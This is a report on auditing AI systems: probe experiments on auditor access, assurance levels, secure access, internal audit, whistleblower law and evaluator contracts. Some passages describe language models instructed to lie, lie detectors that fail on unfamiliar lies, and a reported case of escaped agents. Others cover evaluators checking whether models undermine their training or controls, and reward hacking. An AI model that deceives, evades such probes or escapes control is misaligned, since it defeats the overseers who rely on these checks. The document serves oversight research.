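4. Choose the resources to vary, and the amounts of each.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of resources.
6. Try different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a badly designed probe does not make a resource look useless.
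7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that achieve the same score.

They varied access, data and computing power. Access began with the model's output, then added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

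| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
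| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Fairness

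The classifiers in the first task take five numbers as input, one of which marks the person's group, and answer yes or no. The auditor has to estimate the demographic parity gap:

Δ = | E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0] |

Here f(x) is 1 if the model says yes to person x and 0 if it says no, a is the person's group, and E stands for the average. The outer bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. In the hiring example the tool passed 40% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, so Δ is 0.20. (The four-fifths yardstick divides the two rates instead of subtracting them.)

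More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

This follows from the formula, in which the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees those outputs. The main difficulty is having too few of them. If the true pass rates are 40% and 20%, an auditor who samples 50 people from each group will typically misestimate the gap by about 9 percentage points through chance alone. With 5,000 people from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

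This supports Cen and Alur's case for black-box testing, but only when the question is about outputs. The parity gap does not measure the biased reasoning that Casper and colleagues warn about.

### Manipulated answers

The second task simulates a dishonest developer. Suppose the auditor submits an application from someone who graduated in 1985, but the developer secretly runs the tool on a similar application from a recent graduate and reports that result, "pass". The auditor has to work out that the result belongs to a different application.

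Goyal and colleagues made the deception hard to spot by using substitute inputs that produced the opposite answer from the real ones, with about the same confidence, and were otherwise as similar as possible. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. On average across the different amounts of data and computing power, adding the raw score improved the probe's result by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer improved it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added another 0.05.

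A "yes" looks the same whichever application produced it, so a black-box auditor would have to know the model well enough to predict its answers. The model's internal values contain more traces of the input. The first layer probably helps because it retains details that later layers discard. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the answer. Using a larger probe rarely helped.

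Even with full access, the average gains add up to a score of only about 0.69. The simulated developer was also fairly unsophisticated, because it handed over the genuine internal values for the substitute input. A developer that forged those values might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers consistently would be difficult. But when they dropped the requirement that the two inputs have similar confidence, the raw score was enough for nearly perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the company cheats.

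### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from four language models. In these, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is a city, and the model had a separate instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and could otherwise answer correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

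Access mattered most, but nearly all of its benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. That layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average score reached 0.98.

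The results for Gemma show how a level curve works. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.930. With 3,000 transcripts and only the replies and word probabilities, it scored 0.932. The two combinations lie on practically the same curve, so a company that wanted to keep Gemma's activations private could offer the auditor thirty times as many transcripts instead. For other models, the same trade gives different results:

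| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |

An auditor of Mistral would do better to take the extra transcripts, but an auditor of Qwen would lose a great deal by doing so. A rule that set the access for every audit based on evidence from one model could easily be wrong for the next. The transcripts also need reliable labels that identify which replies are lies, and in a real audit those labels may be harder to get than the activations.

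The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In one such test, a model denied knowing the answer to a question after the user announced a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. When the model lied by picking a wrong multiple-choice answer under similar pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More access sometimes made these results worse, and more data made them worse on average once the probes had access to hidden layers. The probes may have learned to detect signs of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for another reason.

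### What simulated audits cannot show

Researchers can run these experiments only because they already know the right answers and have complete access. They trained the fairness probe on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps were known, whereas a real auditor usually has one hiring tool whose gap is unknown. The small classifiers worked on artificial data. The language models were real, but the lies came from a benchmark, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters.

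Goyal and colleagues point out that the scores are also lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Their scale of access stops at activations and leaves out weights, fine-tuning, training data and documents, so the experiments do not test most of what Casper and colleagues asked for. They do undermine the assumption that more access always makes an audit better. Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

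### Four levels of assurance

A company can pass every test of one model and still be running a more dangerous one internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from correct findings about one part. An audit can also go wrong if the company changes a filter after the test, or protects its public product well but its stored weights badly. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show which of these errors an audit has ruled out.

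| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through black-box access, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including that practice matches the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
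| AAL-3, high | All models in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

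An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. The auditor can then say whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor should be able to detect a large training run that the company has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for cases where even a well-resourced party must be unable to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

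Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In December 2025, most audits fell below both levels. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and only a few, mainly government institutes, had tried anything deeper. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

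In January 2026 they thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. At least one prominent case in 2026 fell well short of that. The outside investigators of OpenAI's escaped agents had six days and could not query the main model.

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues partly support this scale. Their results on manipulated answers fit the idea that an auditor who cannot trust the company needs to see more of the system. But a fairness audit might gain almost nothing from white-box access, and the money would probably be better spent on more test cases.

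### Keeping sensitive material safe

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies seven security risks of giving outsiders this access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it, tampering, evasion of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that outlasts the audit. The research, supported by Google, included three workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

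The report rates these risks for each kind of access. Permission to change a model is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Training data could help a rival reconstruct the model's capabilities. Ordinary queries and evaluation results pose the least risk, though queries can still help someone copy a model or get round its safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

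Auditors and companies can reduce the risks in three main ways. The simplest is to keep the material on the company's premises. Auditors read documents in a supervised room or use a computer that the company provides and monitors. They can take away their conclusions and perhaps their notes, but no copies. This works better for design files and meeting minutes than for tests that require thousands of runs.

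A second method limits who sees what. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who may read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI audit could likewise let one specialist examine the training data and another the security arrangements, and a lead auditor could combine their findings. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting the people involved, giving them only the access their task requires, and making their login details expire automatically.

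Finally, a controlled computing environment can let auditors work on a model without being able to take it away. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the model's weights. A secure enclave goes further and isolates data and code inside the hardware, so that neither side can see what the other wants to protect. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested such a system with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before they can work reliably at scale.

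Some security measures conflict with the purpose of an audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log auditors' sessions and review patterns in their queries. This helps catch thieves but also reveals the tests to the company. Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare its next model for them. A neutral host could perhaps keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

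### Theft, privacy and trade secrets

Model weights shared with outsiders can be stolen. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. None of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involved an evaluator stealing or leaking anything. This is weak reassurance, because companies disclose few such incidents and few evaluators have had deep access so far.

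LLaMA's recipients, however, had their own copies of the model, which auditors seldom need. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment used a compressed summary of the activations, with 256 numbers per layer for each reply. A company could supply these numbers without releasing any weights. The auditor would then have to trust the company to calculate them honestly, unless the calculation ran in an environment the company did not control.

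The risk of theft is a poor reason to deny auditors black-box access to a model already on sale, because any customer can query it. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models' abilities by querying them. Giving auditors extra information, such as word probabilities, adds some risk, since researchers have used these probabilities to work out parts of a commercial model's architecture. Even black-box access to an unreleased model reveals something new, but a company can limit the number of queries and who may send them.

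Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing logs and training data than to sharing a model's internals. The logs in the hiring example contain people's job histories and perhaps their home addresses. The auditor needs the graduation year, the score and the outcome, but often doesn't need the names. If a question requires the full applications, the auditor can analyse them on the vendor's premises and take away only the totals. Even black-box access carries some privacy risk, because researchers have extracted training data from models by querying them.

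Trade secrets are harder to protect. A company can stop auditors from copying files but not from remembering how it trained its model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry such knowledge between them. Confidentiality agreements and restricted teams make this less likely, and companies already accept similar risks with financial auditors and possible buyers. These protections also take staff time, particularly at companies arranging them for the first time. Companies therefore have good reason to be strict about who studies their training methods, but not to refuse access to test results or to a model that auditors can examine without copying.

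## Internal auditors and what they may disclose

Employees who audit their own company avoid most of the access problems that outsiders face. They already work inside its security systems, so showing them a training record or a failed test adds little risk of theft. They can also examine early versions of a system that outsiders will never see. But the company controls what happens to their findings, because employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement, report to someone inside the company, and need permission to publish any of their report. An internal auditor at the hiring vendor could discover within a day that the tool scores graduation years and still have no right to tell the applicants.

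### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing an AI product before its launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The auditors check the product against the company's own principles, such as fairness or privacy, and their findings can lead the company to abandon it.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
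|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it might harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | Stakeholder map; field study based on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and look for gaps | Design checklist; datasheets and model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Adversarial test results; ethical risk analysis chart |
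| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Final risk analysis; plan for repairs; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues explain the stages with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors ask what would happen if the system failed, and they hardly touch the system itself. A faulty photo booth annoys or excludes customers, but a faulty screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

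Mapping includes starting a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. The interviews can reveal choices that test scores don't show, such as accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

The design checklist then shows which records exist. If the product team never wrote a particular record, the auditors can sometimes write it themselves or make the team do so. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that about 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, which gives the auditors a reason to test the booth on older faces.

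The risk chart combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. In the testing stage, the auditors concentrate on the failures they ranked as most serious. They might give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse.

Finally, the auditors and engineers agree on fixes. The photo booth may need more varied training pictures, and the company may cancel the screening tool. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects the documents from every stage so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. The summary report condenses this file.

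Both products are invented, so the paper describes how an audit should work but does not show that one has worked. It also sets no limit on how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so the managers who want to launch the product may end up deciding. Raji and colleagues expect internal audits to produce documents that outsiders can use, but their procedure gives outsiders no right to read them. They acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can become reputation management.

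### A permanent audit department

An audit of one product will not reveal whether a company protects its model weights or follows its own release rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent department that examines the whole organisation. A chief audit executive would run it and report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not require an internal audit department.

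The department would examine models, the systems around them (such as security and monitoring) and how the company makes decisions. Checking only how decisions are made takes little work but can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had left a known vulnerability unpatched.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the department. Employees know the company best and keep sensitive material inside it, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and some may end up auditing safeguards they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option, a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists when needed. The arrangement can change as the company grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, began with a fully outsourced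 department and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits of decision-making, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, and automated checks of logs and access controls. After an unexpected event, a rapid review can deliver limited conclusions within six to eight weeks.

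Professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues divide that information into four types:

| Information | Examples | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | System documentation, test methods | Whether the safeguards are well designed |
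| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Whether the model and its safeguards behave as described |

If the company withholds technical information, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

These recommendations are based on experience in banking and other industries, and nobody has yet tested them at a frontier AI company. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking such companies' overall governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at publicly listed companies, so Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft presumably have internal audit departments, but these may focus on accounts and cybersecurity.

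OpenAI is building an internal audit team. Two of its job advertisements from 2026, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* and *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, describe a team starting "from the ground up" that will work with people at every level up to the board. The advertisements place the jobs in the finance department and list technology, cybersecurity, finance, compliance, operations and data as areas of risk, but do not mention dangerous model capabilities.

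OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee can halt a release and that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had delayed some. The committee could act on an auditor's findings, but somebody would still have to do the audit.

### What can stop a finding inside a company

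Managers can dismiss an auditor, move the work elsewhere or ignore the result. Alex Goryachev, citing an August 2026 *Financial Times* story, writes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Senior staff in several other teams now do that work. The tests may be as good as before, but no single team is responsible for them.

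In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and colleagues with similar concerns may decide that raising them is too risky.

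Companies can also refuse permission to publish. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the five-stage audit procedure, led Google's team on AI ethics. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant research and its authors had submitted it without waiting for the company's review. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in early 2021 and accused her of taking confidential documents. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

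Legal privilege can keep a finding from courts and regulators too. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what employees told company lawyers during an internal investigation. If lawyers direct an AI audit, the company can therefore argue that the interviews and the report are privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, so the auditor cannot waive it.

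But *Upjohn* does not protect the underlying facts. The hiring vendor could withhold its lawyers' analysis of age bias but not the logs that show the pass rates. A company also cannot make an ordinary business report privileged just by involving a lawyer. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. A company that audits its models every year would probably face the same difficulty. In EU competition investigations, the Court of Justice has refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers, though it has not decided whether the same applies under the AI Act.

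Confidentiality agreements can silence people even after they leave. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped its policy of cancelling the equity of former staff who spoke out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat to most of a person's savings can deter them even if it is never carried out. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

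### Whistleblower laws in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both bar frontier developers from punishing employees who make protected reports about AI risks, and from using contracts to prevent those reports.

| | California, since January 2026 | Illinois, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The same |
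| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The same danger, or a breach of the Illinois act |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | The same, plus the state's emergency management and homeland security agency |
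| Anonymous channel | Compulsory for large developers, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors | The same |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with possible legal fees and a temporary court order | No lawsuit under the act itself, but employees can sue under the state's Whistleblower Act |

An employee who makes a report needs reasonable cause to believe it, not proof. The company does not have to show an anonymous report to the officer or director the report is about.

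An internal auditor who checks safeguards against catastrophic risk would probably count as a covered employee, but one who checks a chatbot for racial bias probably would not. The definition also leaves out contractors, including outside evaluators. Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who said that the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

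The threshold for danger is high. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The dismissed OpenAI executive's concerns about child safety would probably not qualify, even if they were well founded.

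Reporting a breach of the law is often easier than reporting a danger. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who finds that managers skipped a promised test can report it without predicting a disaster. In Illinois that duty starts only in 2028, so an auditor there in 2027 would need to find a different breach, such as a misleading statement about risk.

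California's rules for lawsuits favour the employee. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. When deciding on a temporary order, judges must also consider whether the company's behaviour would frighten other employees.

Illinois provides its remedy less directly, through its Whistleblower Act. The state's AI act creates no private right to sue and sets no fine for retaliation, but it amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for disclosing a breach of the AI act. The amendment covers every employee, and employees can sue under the Whistleblower Act for reinstatement and back pay. That act already protects employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no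 minimum number of victims. State laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and the Illinois statute is an exception, as is New York's, though Sayidali and colleagues suggest that New York is the only one.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would protect AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026.

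In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to pass nearly identical protections faster by proposing them as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July because of the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). A discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also contains whistleblower protections.

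Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report AI-related violations of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers, to their superiors, regulators, the Attorney General or Congress. An employee who won a case could get their job back, along with double back pay and damages.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the phrase "appropriately respond". The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to do this, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, breaches of state AI laws and lost equity. A further amendment would forbid agreements that discourage reporting, even if the company never enforces them. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has a similar rule for financial whistleblowers.

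### Reporting to an authority is not publishing

SB 53 would now stop OpenAI from using a contract to keep a covered employee from reporting a serious danger to the Attorney General. It would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to warn the public. The law does not protect employees who take their evidence to journalists, academics or the public, even if the Attorney General does nothing. It also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General can pass a report to legislators or other agencies and, from 2027, must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports.

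Illinois may go slightly further. Its new ban on retaliation for disclosing a breach of the AI act does not specify who must receive the disclosure. A court could read the ban to cover disclosures to a journalist, but no court has considered the question. The ban does not cover disclosures about dangers that don't violate any law.

Grassley's bill does not address public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting it when earlier reports have brought no adequate action, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Their proposal would still exclude classified information. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act applies to reports of violations of the Act, protects public disclosure in broadly similar circumstances. Such protection has some precedent in the United States, although Gitau and colleagues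 call it unprecedented there. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights. The law in that case protects government employees but not the staff of AI companies.

Companies can reply that confidentiality makes staff more candid with internal auditors. Engineers may admit to an auditor that they skipped a test, but not if they expect the admission to be published. Gomez and colleagues note that interviews and incident records can reveal how staff get round safeguards, and that publishing them could do serious damage. Neither they nor Raji and colleagues measure whether confidentiality increases candor, but the effect is plausible.

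This is a good reason to protect interview notes and interviewees, but a weaker one for hiding the conclusions. Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, removed identifying details and made the accounts public. An AI company could similarly disclose that it had released two models without a required test, without naming the employee who admitted it. In a small safety team, managers might still guess who had spoken, so that employee would need protection from retaliation as well as anonymity.

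## Contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually sign a contract with the company before they see anything confidential. The contract sets what they may examine and how much of their findings they may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that companies almost always negotiate these agreements one at a time and keep the terms secret. Readers of a published report therefore seldom know what the evaluators agreed to leave out.

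Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has disclosed more about its agreement than most outside evaluators. In November 2026 it agreed to send staff to work inside OpenAI for six weeks, starting in December, to assess how well the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the main terms.

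### Scope, timing and access

A narrow scope can make a report accurate but useless to the people affected. The vendor in the hiring example could commission an audit of bias by sex and race but not age, and the auditor would never test the effect of graduation year. Contracts with AI developers mostly cover what a model can do and, increasingly, how it tends to behave. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. Transluce will review only a selection of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so readers can learn little from its report about, for example, how well OpenAI protects its models from theft.

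Timing determines how thorough the tests are and whether the results arrive before the product's release. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. The model may also change while they work. Brundage and colleagues report that updates have invalidated earlier results, and that overloaded providers sometimes switch to a weaker version without notice. Unless the contract requires the company to keep the version under test unchanged, the report may describe a model that no customer uses.

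The access clause limits what the evaluator can examine. Transluce will get access to a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' unedited written reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that readers can judge any gaps in the evidence for themselves.

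The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible for anyone working on its premises. A company could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

### Payment and confidentiality

Evaluators who depend on a company's fees may soften their findings to win the next contract. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but accepts free access and computing credits.

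Even an unpaid evaluator may not be fully independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a company's goodwill to test its next model, and may avoid findings that could lead the company to deny them access. The public would then see a milder report and have no way to know why.

Confidentiality clauses can hide the evaluation as well as the company's secrets. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so outsiders cannot ask them about their methods. Outsiders also usually cannot tell whether these assessors are free to discuss the work.

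Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions, and companies often refuse to promise not to train models on those questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust if the evaluators lack privacy, so a confidentiality clause should protect both sides.

### Corrections, redactions and approval

Most companies want to read a report before it appears. This pre-publication review can serve three quite different purposes, as the hiring example shows:

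| The company's right | What the hiring vendor might request | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| To correct facts | Fix the version number of the software | The report becomes more accurate |
| To remove secrets | Cut the formula that weighs applicants' qualifications | The finding survives with less evidence |
| To approve conclusions | Delete the statement that the tool penalises older applicants | The finding disappears |

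In practice, a company can interpret the first two rights so broadly that they work like the third. It might call a conclusion a factual error because it disagrees with the auditor's choice of comparison group, or label the pass rates confidential even though the conclusion depends on them. The contract therefore has to specify who decides these disputes. If the auditor makes the final decision on corrections, the company can still publish a rebuttal.

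Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost anything Transluce learns inside the company. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and can also tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

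A separate term bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If one of these models deceived users more often than the released models do, the committee would learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public would not.

Companies may also use the review period to fix what the evaluator found. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by whether a specific, feasible fix exists. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A general tendency to flatter users, for instance, may have no quick fix, and without a fixed deadline,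 a company waiting for one might delay the report indefinitely.

### The evaluator's name and the end of the contract

A company can benefit from an evaluator's reputation without sharing the evaluator's findings. If the contract lets the company announce that a respected group tested its model but forbids the group to describe the results, customers may assume that the model passed. The British government's AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A contract could forbid the company to advertise a test as a safety certification and let the evaluator publicly correct misleading claims.

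Termination clauses matter most when early results are bad. A company that can end the contract at will, and make the evaluator destroy the data, can stop a damaging report before anyone writes it. To prevent this, the evaluator's rights to publish and to keep evidence have to outlast the contract. Transluce's published list of terms does not include a termination clause, so readers cannot tell what would happen if OpenAI ended the pilot early.

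### What evaluators have disclosed

METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest known case of a company requiring approval of an evaluator's text. METR, which had received sensitive information about the model, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the report. It said this was not true of any other report on its website. Readers cannot tell from the disclosure what OpenAI changed, if anything, but they can tell that the company could have blocked the text.

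Apollo Research also has a pilot with OpenAI, in which six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo considers this "meta-transparency" essential to the pilot. It lets readers learn that information is missing, even if they cannot find out what that information is.

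UK AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than most government evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, but little about its agreements with companies. In May 2024 it released test results for five language models under colour code names. It reported that all five had weak safeguards, but not which companies had made the models.

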